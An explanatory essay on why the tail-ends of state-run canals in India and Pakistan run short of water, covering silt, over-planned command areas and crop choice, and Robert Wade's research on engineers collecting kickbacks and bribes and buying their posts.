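# Corruption and Tail-End Water Shortage in State-Run Canal Irrigation

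## How does a state canal share out water, and why does the tail run short?

Canal irrigation carries water by gravity from a river or reservoir to farmland, through channels that branch into smaller ones. Governments run most of the large networks through an irrigation department, whose engineers and field staff build, operate and repair the canals. According to official figures cited in Mollinga's *Secure Rights and Non-Credibility* (2016), India's large canal schemes could irrigate 47.4 million hectares in 2012, but farmers were using them on 35 million. In Pakistan's Punjab province, the canals run for 37,000 kilometres and feed 58,000 groups of fields, according to Jacoby and Mansuri's *Misgoverning the Commons* (2017).

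Water reaches farmers at the head-end of a canal first and those at the tail-end last, and the tail-end very often gets less than its official share. In the early 1980s Chambers, in *Canal Irrigation Management in India*, cited an estimate that only about half of the land officially counted under canal irrigation in India was getting an effective supply. The rest got erratic and partial watering at best. Robert Wade, who did fieldwork in South India, traced part of the problem to corruption among engineers, but a tail can also run dry without any bribery.

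### From the reservoir to the field

A dam or weir holds the water back, and gates let it into a main canal. Branch canals leave the main canal, distributaries leave the branches, and smaller channels called minors leave the distributaries. Outlets along these channels are openings that let water out of the department's canal, each supplying the fields of a group of farmers. The Committee on Pricing of Irrigation Water notes in *Statewise/Projectwise irrigated Area, Water Used and O&M Costs*, an inventory for India's Planning Commission, that there may or may not be a gate where each smaller channel begins. The government builds everything down to the outlet, and farmers are responsible for maintaining the field channels below it.

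*Protective Irrigation in South India* (Mollinga 1992) describes who controls the water in the Tungabhadra Left Bank Canal in Karnataka. A board representing two states and the central government divides the reservoir's water among several canals. The Left Bank Canal runs for 227 kilometres and supplies 87 distributaries. Four divisions of the irrigation department each manage one stretch of it. Department staff set the gate at the head of each distributary, and a junior employee called a gangman adjusts the gates on the outlets, which are pipes that each serve some 40 to 60 hectares.

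The department has no formal role below the outlet. Dozens of farmers share the flow there, usually by taking weekly turns, with the length of each turn proportional to the size of the farmer's plot. A week has 168 hours, so in a unit of 42 hectares each hectare gets the whole flow for four hours a week.

This canal's design assumes a constant flow, so staff should only need to set the gates at the start of the season. But Mollinga found that farmers move the gates themselves or persuade the gangman to raise theirs and lower someone else's. Farmers also guard outlets at night. The department patrols at night too, and in tense periods it often hires extra gangmen from tail-end villages.

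The last step is different in Pakistan's Punjab, where staff operate gates on the main canals but the outlets have none. The width of the opening fixes how much water passes, so a group of farmers that wants more must enlarge it or find another way through the bank.

### The department's ranks and its two jobs

A Chief Engineer is in charge. Under him, Superintending Engineers each oversee several divisions, an Executive Engineer runs each division, and Assistant Engineers run the sub-divisions. Supervisors or Junior Engineers look after sections of canal, with gate operators and patrol staff below them. In a canal maintenance manual from USAID, the American government's aid agency, repair plans go up through the same ranks for approval, from Junior Engineer to Chief Engineer. In the state of Madhya Pradesh, the *MP Irrigation Rules 1974* allow the Chief Engineer to divide each sub-division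 into smaller charges and place field staff in them, or to delegate this power to Superintending or Executive Engineers.

The department operates the canals, deciding when they open, how much water enters each channel and whose gate is closed. It also gives construction and maintenance jobs, known as works, to private contractors. In a typical tender notice, from the West Bengal Irrigation and Waterways Department (2024), contractors send a separate sealed bid for each job to an Executive Engineer of the Canals Division and inspect the documents at his office. The Executive Engineer therefore deals with both the water and the contracts.

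Much of the maintenance is dull and repetitive. The Committee on Pricing of Irrigation Water lists digging out silt, clearing weeds and shrubs, plugging leaks, replacing bent gate rods and cracked rubber seals, and repairing holes that rats and crabs make in the banks. Neglecting any one of these tasks may go unnoticed for a season, but over several years it changes how the canal divides its water.

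### What the tail is owed, and how to measure it

Each canal and outlet is entitled to an authorised flow, which the department calculates from its command area, the land it is officially meant to irrigate (in South India, the *ayacut*). In Pakistan's Punjab, water is allocated in proportion to cultivable area, and fixed weekly turns divide it among individual farmers. The rules on the Tungabhadra canal are far more detailed. The government specified which crop each plot could grow and in which season, and published the list in the State Gazette. Growing an unauthorised crop, or irrigating land outside the plan, is an offence that carries a fine.

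Engineers express the ration as a "duty", the number of acres that a steady flow of one cubic foot per second must irrigate. Mollinga gives the planned duty as 65 acres for rice and 175 for rainy-season light crops such as sorghum and millet. This works out to 1.08 litres a second for a hectare of rice and 0.40 for a hectare of light crops, which would need about 0.70 for full growth. The planners deliberately spread the water thinly to protect as many farmers as possible against famine. As a result, almost every farmer on such a canal, head or tail, could profitably use more water than the law allows.

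To see whether water arrives as authorised, engineers use the delivery performance ratio. It divides the water that actually passes a point on the canal by the water authorised to pass it. Jacoby and Mansuri add up daily flows over a season:

$$\text{delivery performance ratio} = \frac{\text{sum of actual daily flows}}{\text{sum of authorised daily flows}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the season's total was right, though the water may still have come on the wrong days. India's Central Water Commission (2014) defines a similar measure, the capacity factor, which compares a canal's average supply with its authorised full supply.

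A low ratio at the tail may mean only that the whole channel is short of water, not that farmers upstream took too much. If the ratio is 0.6 at both the head and the tail, everyone is short by the same proportion. If it is 0.9 at the head and 0.6 at the tail, water is being lost or misdirected along the way. Jacoby and Mansuri therefore define tail shortage as the head's ratio minus the tail's.

### Ten outlets

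In a hypothetical canal, ten equal outlets each have a right to one unit of water, and ten units enter at the top. If every outlet takes its unit, the canal is empty just after the tenth, as it should be.

If the upper outlets each take two units, the first five exhaust the canal and the other five get nothing. The delivery performance ratio is still 1 at the head of the canal. Below the second outlet it is 0.75, because six units pass where eight should. Below the fourth it is 0.33, with two units out of six, and below the fifth it is zero.

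Even a modest excess at each upper outlet, hardly visible at any one of them, can leave the last outlets dry. If the first eight outlets take one and a quarter units each instead of one, they use up the supply and the last two get nothing.

Jacoby and Mansuri use the same logic in their economic model. They assume that each outlet draws water until more would add nothing to its crops, so the number of outlets served is the total supply divided by what each one takes. They also assume that each extra unit of water adds less than the one before, which makes unequal sharing wasteful as well as unfair. If the first unit at an outlet yields ten sacks of grain and the second only four (again, invented figures), equal shares produce 100 sacks along the canal and the skewed division produces 70.

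On long canals, water seeps away before it reaches the far end, so the most productive division would give the tail somewhat less. Simulations that Jacoby and Mansuri cite suggest that this matters only over considerable distances, and the channels in their own study had a median length of nine kilometres.

The upper outlets in the example might have taken two units because their farmers bribed a gangman, because they planted rice, or because silt in the canal bed raised the water level at their openings. The tail can also run short when no outlet takes too much. If every outlet draws exactly one unit but two units leak through the bed, the last two outlets get nothing. Whatever the cause, the last farmers in the queue bear the shortage unless someone actively shares it out.

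### Shortage without corruption

Seepage explains less of the tail shortage on government channels than it seems to. In Pakistan's Punjab, the designers allowed for it by reducing the authorised flow with distance from the head and making the tail outlets wider to compensate. Ordinary seepage should therefore not affect the delivery performance ratio, which falls only when losses exceed the design allowance. The rotation within farmers' own watercourses, which are mostly unlined, makes no such allowance. Jacoby and Mansuri found that land at the top of a watercourse was worth 15 per cent more per acre than land at the bottom. There is no department gate between the two, so physical loss is the natural explanation for much of that gap.

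As silt settles, it raises the water level near the head of the channel. The flow through an ungated outlet depends on how high the water stands against it, so the head outlets draw more than their share without anyone touching them. Less water reaches the tail, so the level there drops and the tail outlets draw less, even if the amount entering the canal stays the same.

Interrupted supply hurts the tail because an empty canal has to fill before water reaches the end. If the flow stops early, the head may have been watered reasonably well while the tail has received nothing. The problem often begins far upstream of the farmers. Mirjat, Li and Chandio measured the flow into all 11 secondary channels of one subdivision in Sindh, Pakistan, from 2010 to 2012, and found that the supply entering them was very unreliable. Chambers mentions an outlet in Gujarat where the flow varied from less than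 half a cubic foot per second to two in a single day, so timed turns could not share the water reliably. Sometimes the whole canal is shut. In November 2026 the closure of the Sirhind Canal delayed about 30 per cent of wheat sowing in the Malwa region of Indian Punjab and left farmers dependent on groundwater, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026).

Money for upkeep is scarce, partly because farmers pay so little. Mollinga puts the collection rate for water fees in India at 2 to 8 per cent, which leaves repairs dependent on the state budget. The Committee on Pricing of Irrigation Water found that operation and maintenance cost an average of 74 rupees a hectare in Kerala and 150 in Madhya Pradesh on the schemes in one World Bank programme between 1980 and 1992. It warned that misreporting might explain some of the differences between projects. Even an accurate low figure could mean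 either that a canal is cheap to run or that nobody is maintaining it.

Some departments do keep up with the work. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that workers in the Etah district of Uttar Pradesh had cleared silt from 353 kilometres of canal for the winter crops. By contrast, *Water-starved canals leave farmland barren* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that farmers and officials in Sindh blamed delayed rehabilitation for dry farmland. Staffing also matters. When Mollinga returned to the Tungabhadra canal in 2015, he found that the department had considerably fewer staff posted along it than a decade earlier.

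Some canals are planned to serve more land than their water can supply. The Hemavathy scheme in Karnataka was first conceived around 1970 as an intensive system for growing rice. An informant told Mollinga that downstream constituencies pressed to be included, and that within 10 to 15 years the planned command area had grown four- or five-fold while the available water stayed the same. Honest operation of the gates could not give that whole area the supply originally planned. Even a careful plan allows for some shortage. In the Krishna basin, which includes the Tungabhadra, the authorities based allocations on a river flow they expected in only three years out of four.

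The official table of flows along the Tungabhadra main canal assumes that farmers grow the authorised crops, and Mollinga calls it totally unrealistic. The engineers in each division therefore keep an informal table with more plausible figures, which they use to manage disputes between divisions. Unrealistic targets also make the delivery performance ratio harder to interpret, because it divides the actual flow by the authorised flow. Where the authorised flow was never achievable, a ratio may be low partly because the plan was too optimistic.

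The choice of crops was probably the main cause of the tail-end shortage on this canal. Two seasons of rice use four to five times as much water as the single light crop in the plan. The plan gave rice just under 10 per cent of the irrigated area, but according to Mollinga it covered an average of 29 per cent between 1977–78 and 1991–92, with a peak of 43 per cent. The canal's history explains much of this. The reservoir was ready in 1953 but the canal system only in 1968, so for 15 years the upper reaches had abundant water and did not have to share it with the tail. India was short of food, and government policy favoured growing as much as possible. Experienced rice farmers from coastal Andhra Pradesh bought land and settled there. By the time the lower canals opened, rice growing was established upstream, and the leading rice farmers had the votes and connections to defend it.

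### Why a dry tail proves so little

All of this makes it harder to detect an official who is selling water. In September 2026 farmers on the D-26 canal in Telangana, South India, complained that water was reaching only the first five of its 26 kilometres. Telangana Today's *Farmers seek irrigation water as D-26 canal fails to reach tail-end areas* (2026) reports two causes. Nobody had desilted the canal for two years, and a layer of sand, stones and vegetation two feet deep had built up in it. Larger farmers upstream were also pumping water from it without authorisation. Crops were withering on roughly 3,000 acres. Nobody can tell from the dry fields how much of that loss came from the silt and how much from the pumps, or whether any official was paid to ignore the pumps.

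Better measurement helps only up to a point. Water seeps, evaporates and keeps flowing through the night, when few people are watching. Chambers thought this difficulty was one reason researchers had neglected how canal water is distributed for so long. In Pakistan's Punjab, the department keeps daily records from gauges at the head and tail of each channel but has no gauges at the outlets in between, so it can tell from the records that water went missing but not where. Jacoby and Mansuri treat tail shortage as a noisy measure of water theft, because variable flow into the channel can also cause it.

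Corruption can also contribute to seemingly innocent causes of shortage, such as silt. In Punjab, desilting takes place during the canal closures each January, and the department decides whether and how to dredge a given channel. Head-end farmers gain from silt, so they have reason to lobby against its removal, and Jacoby and Mansuri count suppressed maintenance as a form of water theft. The canal and its gauge readings will be the same whether an engineer leaves the silt as a favour to head-end farmers or has no budget to remove it.

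## How did engineers in South India make money from water and contracts?

Engineers, contractors and farmers may know what cannot be learned from the gauge readings, and Robert Wade asked them in the late 1970s. His paper *The System of Administrative and Political Corruption* (1982) describes an irrigation department in South India whose engineers collected large illegal incomes from contractors and farmers. They passed part of the money to their superiors and to politicians.

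### How Wade found out

Wade worked at the Institute of Development Studies at the University of Sussex and later at the World Bank. He had gone to South India to study how canals were run, and came to think he could not explain this without including the bribes. According to *Black Incomes from Public Expenditure*, a chapter on illicit income by NIPFP, a public finance institute in New Delhi, he made six visits to the same small area between 1976 and 1981, each lasting one to four months. He talked informally with dozens of irrigation engineers, other officials and farmers. He thought a random sample and a structured questionnaire would be useless for this subject, so he relied on living in the area and repeatedly questioning both those who paid bribes and those who collected them.

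The 1982 paper does not name the state. In *How to Make 'Street Level' Bureaucracies Work Better*, published ten years later, Wade says he did his fieldwork in Andhra Pradesh from 1975 to 1982, so that is almost certainly the state. He most likely left it unnamed because his informants had described crimes, including their own. A canal division has only one Executive Engineer at a time, so the name of a canal and a year would have been enough to identify the engineer.

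Engineers drew their illegal income mainly from the works budget and from farmers in the command area. A farmer who bribes an engineer bears the loss himself, but NIPFP points out that an engineer's cut of a maintenance contract comes from the public account. The contractor can recover what he pays by charging more or doing less work, so neither he nor the engineer has much reason to complain.

### Money from works

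Each division received a yearly grant for maintenance and spent it on private contractors. The Executive Engineer usually decided which tender to accept. By long-established custom, the contractor returned 8½ per cent of the contract's value to the division's staff. The Executive Engineer took 2½ per cent and the clerks 1 per cent. The Assistant Engineer and the Supervisor, who were closer to the site, split the other 5 per cent.

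The custom was older than Wade's fieldwork. In 1964 the government's Santhanam Committee on corruption heard that contractors on public works usually paid 7 to 11 per cent in bribes, and that anyone who refused had trouble getting his bills paid. By the time a contractor submits a bill, he has already bought materials and hired labour, so officials can easily press him for a bribe.

Two recent cases from Telangana, which was part of Andhra Pradesh until 2014, show how engineers can demand bribes to record contractors' work or clear their bills. Before the department pays, an engineer has to enter the finished work in a measurement book. Telangana Today's *ACB traps Irrigation AE in Peddapalli* (2024) reports that anti-corruption officers caught an Assistant Engineer allegedly taking Rs 20,000 to make such an entry for work worth Rs 90,000, after first asking for half the work's value. Telangana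 Today's *ACB arrests Irrigation executive engineer for accepting bribe from contractor* (2025) reports that officers accused an Executive Engineer of demanding Rs 100,000 to clear bills of Rs 5 million and settling for Rs 75,000.

The 8½ per cent was the minimum, and assumed that contractors did the job to specification, which Wade found they almost never did. They cheated on materials, and the savings normally raised the officers' total take to at least 25 per cent of the value of the work, and sometimes to 50 per cent. According to NIPFP, the usual methods on irrigation projects include substandard materials, inflated bills and false muster rolls. A muster roll is the attendance list for hired labour, and a contractor can add names to it to charge for workers who never came.

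The government's auditors were unlikely to notice poor construction, because the state's Accountant General checked the accounts and nobody independent checked the physical quantities. Wade concluded that charging the correct price for a bad structure was a safer way to cheat than inflating the price of a good one, which might show up on paper. The audit restrained overcharging but left officers and contractors free to save money by skimping on the work.

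Some maintenance is especially hard to check afterwards. A concrete wall can be drilled, but once a canal is full again it takes some effort to find out how much silt the contractor dug from its bed, and cleared vegetation grows back. Andhra High Court's *M. Srinivasulu Reddy vs State Inspector Of Police* (1991) records an allegation made in the Andhra Pradesh state assembly in 1981, the last year of Wade's visits, that officials had given contractors more than Rs 6 million of jungle clearance work in the Nellore irrigation circle without calling for tenders. The allegation shows that large sums could go on clearing vegetation, where an official who wanted to cheat would have little to fear from a later inspection, but it does not show that anyone took a bribe.

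### One contract through the ranks

The table applies Wade's percentages to a hypothetical Rs 100,000 contract let by a division to clear and repair a stretch of canal. The right-hand column shows how 25 per cent, his lower estimate of the total, would be split if the officers divided all of it in the customary proportions. They may well have divided the extra money differently.

| Recipient | Customary cut of 8½ per cent (Rs) | Total take of 25 per cent (Rs) |
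|---|---:|---:|
| Executive Engineer | 2,500 | 7,350 |
| Assistant Engineer and Supervisor together | 5,000 | 14,700 |
| Clerks | 1,000 | 2,950 |
| Left for the work and the contractor's profit | 91,500 | 75,000 |

At Wade's upper estimate, only Rs 50,000 would be left before the contractor took a profit. In all three cases, the division would record Rs 100,000 as spent on maintenance.

The Executive Engineer's share of each contract was small, but he collected from every contract in his division and from irrigators as well. Wade estimated that in the late 1970s an Executive Engineer made at least Rs 260,000 a year in illegal income, about nine times his official salary, which averaged Rs 28,500 with allowances. An Assistant Engineer probably made about Rs 80,000 illegally, perhaps Rs 30,000 from works and Rs 50,000 from farmers, on top of a salary of about Rs 23,000.

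These were gross incomes. Officers had often paid heavily for their posts, and the money for that had to come from somewhere.

The estimates can be roughly checked against each other. If the Assistant Engineer and the Supervisor split their share equally, the Assistant Engineer would earn Rs 2,500 from the contract in the table under the customary cut and Rs 7,350 under the larger one. To make Rs 30,000 a year, he would need between about Rs 400,000 and Rs 1.2 million of contracts in his sub-division, depending mostly on how much cheating went on beyond the customary percentage. Wade's percentages are therefore probably more reliable than his annual totals. Engineers and contractors had to know the going rate to do business, but perhaps only the officer himself could have added up his yearly income.

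### Money from irrigators

The Assistant Engineer therefore made more from water than from contracts. Wade explains that farmers often paid far less for canal water than they would have paid to avoid going without it, and the irrigation staff who decided who got the water could collect the difference. Their superiors had trouble checking on them. Information about the canal went up the ranks one level at a time, so the staff at each level had some monopoly over what the next level knew. An Assistant Engineer who told his Executive Engineer that a distributary was short of water could be fairly confident that nobody else would contradict him.

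Farmers paid the staff to send water to their fields during shortages and not to carry out threats to cut them off. Farmers who grew rice on land zoned for a crop that needs less water also paid the staff to overlook the offence and let them have the extra water. Mollinga found that rice covered about three times its planned share of the land on the Tungabhadra canal, so there could be many such offences.

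The crop zones often made no ecological sense, so Wade did not think that stopping the payments and enforcing the zones strictly would solve the problem on their own. A bribe may sometimes have bought permission to grow a sensible crop. But the extra water for that crop could leave less for farmers further down the canal, who had no say in the deal.

A small charge on each farmer was enough to produce a large income. If an Assistant Engineer's sub-division covered 20,000 acres (an invented figure), his Rs 50,000 would come to only Rs 2.50 an acre, a minor burden if spread evenly. But the payments fell unevenly because some villages were easier to threaten than others, and other officials also collected money.

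### Why an unreliable canal pays better

A farmer who is certain of getting water has no reason to pay for it. If he is certain of getting none, paying is pointless. An engineer can collect most from farmers who are unsure whether the water will come and believe that he can make the difference. A simple formula, which is a gloss on Wade's argument rather than part of it, makes this clearer:

$$\text{most a farmer would pay} = (p_0 - p_1) \times L$$

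Here $L$ is what the farmer loses if the water fails to arrive, $p_0$ is his estimate of the chance of that happening if he does not pay, and $p_1$ is his estimate if he does.

Suppose a missed watering would cost a farmer Rs 1,000 an acre. In an ordinary season he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of missing it, which a bribe would cut to 5 per cent, so he would pay up to Rs 50 an acre. Then he hears that the reservoir is low. The canal has as much water as before, but he now puts the risk at 50 per cent without a bribe and 10 per cent with one, so he would pay up to Rs 400 an acre.

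Wade reports that engineers made money by cutting off water to vulnerable areas, some upstream and some at the tail, by threatening to do so, or merely by spreading rumours of a shortage. Spreading rumours was easiest, since the engineer did not have to touch a gate and would be hard to discipline for predicting a shortage. Wade thought the engineers' interest in keeping farmers uncertain did more harm to the canals than any single bribe.

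Engineers could sometimes make money from water without deliberately running the canal badly. Real shortages were common enough, and an engineer could just not tell farmers when the next water would come. Wade found that the department often neglected to tell farmers about changes in supply. Some of this may have been ordinary bad administration, which looks the same from outside.

Once farmers know that some engineers spread rumours, they have reason to suspect a truthful warning too. Wade reports that farmers did not trust the department's announcements about when the canal would open or close, or how much water there was. If an Executive Engineer warned that water would be short in the second season, farmers were liable to take it as a sign that he was ready for bribes. An honest engineer therefore had no good way to warn them when the reservoir was half empty. If they planted rice anyway,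 the shortage would be worse.

### From distrust to a dry tail

In a later paper, *Trust as a Factor in Canal Performance*, Wade works out what farmers do when they cannot rely on the department. He begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model in which people who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A farmer would most like to take water freely while everyone else keeps to the rules. His second choice is for everyone to keep to the rules, his third is for everyone to take water freely, and his last is to be the only one who keeps to the rules. Whatever the others do, he does better by taking water freely, so all the farmers do so and end up with their third choice, although they would all have preferred the second.

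Wade thinks this is too pessimistic about farmers. He argues that many would hold back if they were confident that others would too and that they would still receive their fair share. They mainly want to avoid being the only ones who lose out. He admits that this is hypothetical, and that the experimental evidence on fairness comes from settings rather far from irrigation. But if he is right, whether farmers obey the rules depends a good deal on whether they believe the water will come on time, and engineers who make money from rumours of shortage destroy that belief.

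Engineers can cause a shortage at the tail without selling the tail's water, by making farmers upstream nervous about their supply. A head-end farmer who doubts next week's supply has good reason to take extra this week, and he does not have to bribe anyone if he can open the gate himself at night. In the earlier example of ten outlets, the last two ran dry when the first eight took one and a quarter units each instead of one, and farmers could plausibly take that much extra as insurance.

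Wade borrows the phrase "syndrome of anarchy" from Henry Hart, another student of Indian canals, to describe how farmers and canal staff discourage each other. Farmers break the rules because they do not expect water on time, and officials see no point in working hard to deliver it because they expect farmers to break the rules. A farmer who distrusts the official supply also has more reason to bribe officials for a private one.

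Corruption was not the only reason for distrust. The same paper describes officers who changed posts every 15 to 20 months or sooner and had little experience or training in running canals. Transport was poor, and farmers rarely saw the officers. The field staff who worked the gates came from landless families and had little standing in the villages. Even an honest department organised like this would probably struggle to persuade a head-end farmer to leave his gate alone. Bribes also gave some engineers a reason to prefer this situation.

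Wade thinks harsher penalties, which canal managers usually ask for, are the wrong response to water theft, because punishment works only when a small minority breaks the rules. Where most farmers are ready to break them, no government can afford to police every outlet. He wants the department to act first, by showing over a sustained period that it can deliver predictable amounts of water if farmers do not interfere.

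### Why engineers resisted reform

Such a department would collect much less from its farmers. In the 1982 paper, Wade expects engineers to oppose any reform that would weaken their hold over operation and maintenance. He reports that the department showed no interest in involving farmers more systematically in major decisions. In one southern state the government, prompted by the World Bank, had set up a separate department of Command Area Development to improve the performance of existing canals. The Irrigation Department fought it, even over its work below the outlets, where irrigation engineers had little formal role. It fought harder when the new department tried to influence how the main canals were run.

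Departments often defend their territory even when no bribes are at stake, so this quarrel is weaker evidence than it may seem. Wade argues more persuasively that corruption would blunt engineers' interest in canal operation as a serious profession. An Executive Engineer and his Assistant Engineers were in effect running a large financial business, with contracts to let, percentages to collect and superiors to satisfy, and they could make plenty of money without running the canal well.

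Wade also gives reasons why an honest engineer might find canal operation dull and unrewarding. The Irrigation Department was mainly a construction organisation, and its income did not depend on what farmers paid for water. Operation and maintenance took a tiny part of its budget and perhaps only a tenth of an engineer's career, so he would expect to make his reputation by building things. Corruption and the career structure both worked against good canal operation, and Wade's evidence does not separate their effects.

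Wade's proposals follow fairly directly from his account of uncertainty. He wanted many more small reservoirs along the canals, between the dam and the fields. The department would fill them on a fixed schedule announced well in advance, and farmers would take more responsibility for sharing out the water from there, as they already did with village reservoirs. Farmers who could see the water level for themselves would be much harder to frighten with rumours. The main obstacle was cost, especially for land. Wade also recommended training canal managers in agronomy and management as well as engineering, though he admitted that training is often recommended for bureaucracies and often doesn't work.

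### Bribes that brought water to the tail

Wade thinks bribery may sometimes have helped the tail-end villages. These villages could pay the staff to patrol the upstream gates more vigorously and get water down to them. He writes that some villages and distributaries would almost certainly have gone without water during a shortage if the staff had not worked unusually hard, which they did because the villages were paying them.

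The economic case for this is quite good. In the invented yields used earlier, if a head outlet takes two units of water and a tail outlet gets none, moving one unit to the tail loses four sacks of grain at the head and gains ten at the tail. The tail farmers could offer the staff the value of five sacks for that unit and still be well ahead, while upstream farmers would offer at most the value of four to keep it. Wade found what seemed to be cases where sending more water down reduced upstream yields by less than it raised yields at the tail. In those cases the bribe made irrigation fairer and more productive, and without it the staff would have had no reason to make the effort.

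The economist Nathaniel Leff had made a broader argument of this kind about business in 1964, when he suggested that bribes could encourage investment in poor countries by making government more predictable for the firms that paid. Wade was sceptical that this applied to canals. A bribe may make the water supply more predictable for the village that pays, but engineers who collect bribes have an interest in making it less predictable for everyone.

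He also had the strong impression that payments did not bring enough water to the tail to offset that harm. He attributes this to the staff having easier ways to earn money. Getting water to the tail in a dry season means patrolling for long hours and confronting upstream farmers who want to keep it. Staff could make money with much less effort through contracts, threats or rumours, so even a bribe large enough to justify the harder work may not have persuaded them to do it.

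The claim about fairness also depends on what the bribe is compared with. The tail villages were often paying for water that was already theirs under the official allocation, while head-end farmers could take more than their share for nothing. For a village about to lose its crop, paying was clearly better than getting no water, but the village was still worse off than it would have been if officials had followed the allocation.

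Wade gave two reasons why ending the illegal payments might have drawbacks. First, irrigation took more than half of the development budget in some Indian states, although projects needed five to ten years or more to produce results. He suggested that the steady flow of contracts and illegal income may partly explain why politicians with short horizons supported it so consistently. Without that incentive, they might have funded less irrigation. Second, engineers who lost their illegal incomes would press for higher salaries, and if the government raised taxes to pay them, income would probably be distributed less equally. Neither point persuaded him that corruption was harmless on balance.

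### How far to trust the interviews

Almost all of this evidence comes from what people told Wade in private. NIPFP considered his paper the most persuasive empirical work it had found on illicit income from public spending. It also noted that such evidence is corroborated mainly by other interviews rather than by documents, and thought it unwise to dismiss but open to legitimate doubt.

People had reasons to overstate or understate the payments to the researcher. A farmer with a dry field might exaggerate what his neighbours had paid, and an engineer stuck in a design office might exaggerate what his luckier colleagues earned. Engineers who took money would understate their own share. Talking to both farmers and engineers helps, because they are unlikely to have the same reason to invent the same rate, but it does not help if both have heard the same rumour. Engineers gained from farmers'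 fear of shortages, and may also have gained from farmers' belief that everyone else was paying.

The interviews are fairly strong evidence for the customary rates. Many people had to know the rates, Wade could ask about them again on later visits, and 8½ per cent falls within the range that the Santhanam Committee had heard more than a decade earlier. The estimates of annual income are less certain, and Wade qualified his estimate for the Assistant Engineer with a "probably" and a "perhaps". But even if his figure for Executive Engineers were twice the true one, their illegal income would still have been more than four times their salary. Wade worked in one small area of a state whose Irrigation Department had about 40,000 employees, so his rates may not hold elsewhere, and NIPFP warn against applying a rate found in one kind of spending to all the others.

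Arrests also provide evidence, but the sample is skewed because they tend to reveal deals that broke down. A contractor who pays the usual percentage and recovers it by skimping on materials has no reason to report it, yet in both Telangana cases the contractor himself went to the anti-corruption bureau. The Executive Engineer allegedly demanded 2 per cent of the bills, close to the 2½ per cent that Wade had reported for that rank some 45 years earlier. The Assistant Engineer allegedly settled for 22 per cent, and the contractor may have complained because he wanted so much.

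The effect on the tail is the hardest part to establish through interviews. Farmers can say that they paid and that the water came two days later, but they usually cannot know whether it would have come anyway, or which fields upstream went short as a result. To find out, researchers would have to measure the flow at many points along the canal and compare places where officials were more and less open to influence.

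## Why did honest engineers not stop it?

An engineer who refused bribes could be kept out of canal posts or removed from them. In the department Wade studied, ministers and senior officers decided who ran the canals, and they sold many of those posts. An engineer who would not pay was unlikely to get a canal division. If he got one and then refused to collect money or favour the right contractors, his superiors could transfer him. Wade thought transfers were the main hold that politicians had over officials.

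### What a canal post cost

Engineers wanted posts in operation and maintenance, where they could make money from contracts and water. Design and inspection offered much less. According to NIPFP, Wade estimated that an Executive Engineer paid between Rs 50,000 and Rs 400,000 for a transfer to a canal division. The minister made these appointments, and the price depended on how much illegal income the division could produce. Assistant Engineers paid Rs 25,000 to Rs 50,000, which senior officers of the department shared with one or two local members of the state legislature.

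The highest price was about 14 years of an Executive Engineer's official pay. An honest engineer would have had to get the money from his family or a lender, with no way of earning it back.

In a rough model, which is not Wade's own, the most an engineer would pay for a post is

$$\text{highest price worth paying} = (m - m_0) \times T$$

where $m$ is the illegal income he expects each month in the canal post, $m_0$ is what he could make illegally each month where he is now, and $T$ is the number of months he expects to stay.

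Suppose two engineers in a design office, where neither has any illegal income, want to run the same irrigation division for 18 months. One would take only the customary percentages, worth Rs 8,000 a month. The other would also threaten farmers and let contractors cheat, for a total of Rs 20,000 a month. (These figures are invented.) The first could pay up to Rs 144,000 for the post without losing money, and the second up to Rs 360,000. If the minister sells to the higher bidder, the division goes to the engineer who will do it more harm, and one who intends to take nothing cannot compete.

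*The Market for Public Office* (Wade, 1985) describes an Indian state where politicians cannot dismiss civil servants or set their pay, but can charge for lucrative posts and threaten to transfer officers who fail to deliver money.

### Earning it back

The table compares these prices with official salaries and Wade's estimates of yearly illegal income (Rs 260,000 for an Executive Engineer, Rs 80,000 for an Assistant Engineer).

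| Post and price | Price in years of official salary | Months of illegal income needed to recover it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Executive Engineer, Rs 50,000 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Executive Engineer, Rs 400,000 | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| Assistant Engineer, Rs 25,000 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Assistant Engineer, Rs 50,000 | 2.2 | 7.5 |

Wade found that officers changed posts every 15 to 20 months or sooner. Most buyers could therefore expect a good profit. The table uses an average income, and the most expensive divisions presumably earned a good deal more, so the highest price may not have been the bad bargain it appears to be.

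An early transfer could turn the profit into a loss. An Executive Engineer who paid Rs 200,000, a price within Wade's range, would need a little over nine months to recover it at the average rate. If the minister moved him after six months, he would be Rs 70,000 short, which was about two and a half years' salary.

Engineers did not know how long a posting would last. If they had known it would last exactly one year, they could have offered less for it. An engineer who hopes for 18 months but may get six has good reason to collect as much as he can at the start. He also has little reason to worry about the canal's condition in three years, when somebody else will be in charge of it. If he saves money on desilting, he will probably have left before the tail runs dry.

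The price of the post also gave engineers a financial reason not to insist on good work from contractors. An Executive Engineer would have to award Rs 8 million of contracts to recover Rs 200,000 from his customary 2½ per cent alone. If contractors cheated enough to raise the officers' total take to 25 per cent, and the officers split it in the usual proportions, he would need to award only Rs 2.7 million.

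Wade mentions that even after an Executive Engineer had bought his post, the minister who sold it to him might press him for more money.

### Where the money went

Politicians also needed money to run for office. People in Wade's area said that a candidate for the state legislature needed at least Rs 100,000 available, except perhaps in seats reserved for the Scheduled Castes, the groups once treated as untouchable. In the 1981 local elections, a serious candidate for village head could expect to spend Rs 30,000 to Rs 50,000 on a contested seat in an average-sized village. Even Rs 30,000 was more than an Executive Engineer's annual salary.

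Some of this money bought votes, especially from low-caste and Scheduled Caste voters, while members of the dominant castes were more likely to vote with their faction. After the election, ministers might also have to pay the chief minister, the head of the state government, for the portfolio they wanted. Wade suggested this was perhaps one reason the number of portfolios had grown.

He described the result as a special circuit of money. Engineers collected money from farmers and the works budget, then passed part of it to legislators and, above all, to ministers. The politicians spent it on short-term benefits for voters, and those who won office gained control over engineers' transfers and could sell the posts again. At the highest price, the sale of one canal division post would cover the minimum campaign funds of four candidates for the legislature.

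Irrigation was an especially valuable department to control because it spent a great deal of money and its decisions about water could make a community prosperous or ruin a politician's chances there. Politicians also needed favours from officials for their supporters, so they cared who held a post even when nobody had paid for it. For example, a contractor who had helped with a campaign would want contracts and an engineer who passed his work.

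Wade had better evidence for the first half of this circuit than for the second. His informants could tell him what posts cost and what politicians demanded, but they were less likely to know how much of his income from transfers a minister spent on votes and how much he kept. Wade offered the whole circuit only as a model that was quite plausible once spelled out.

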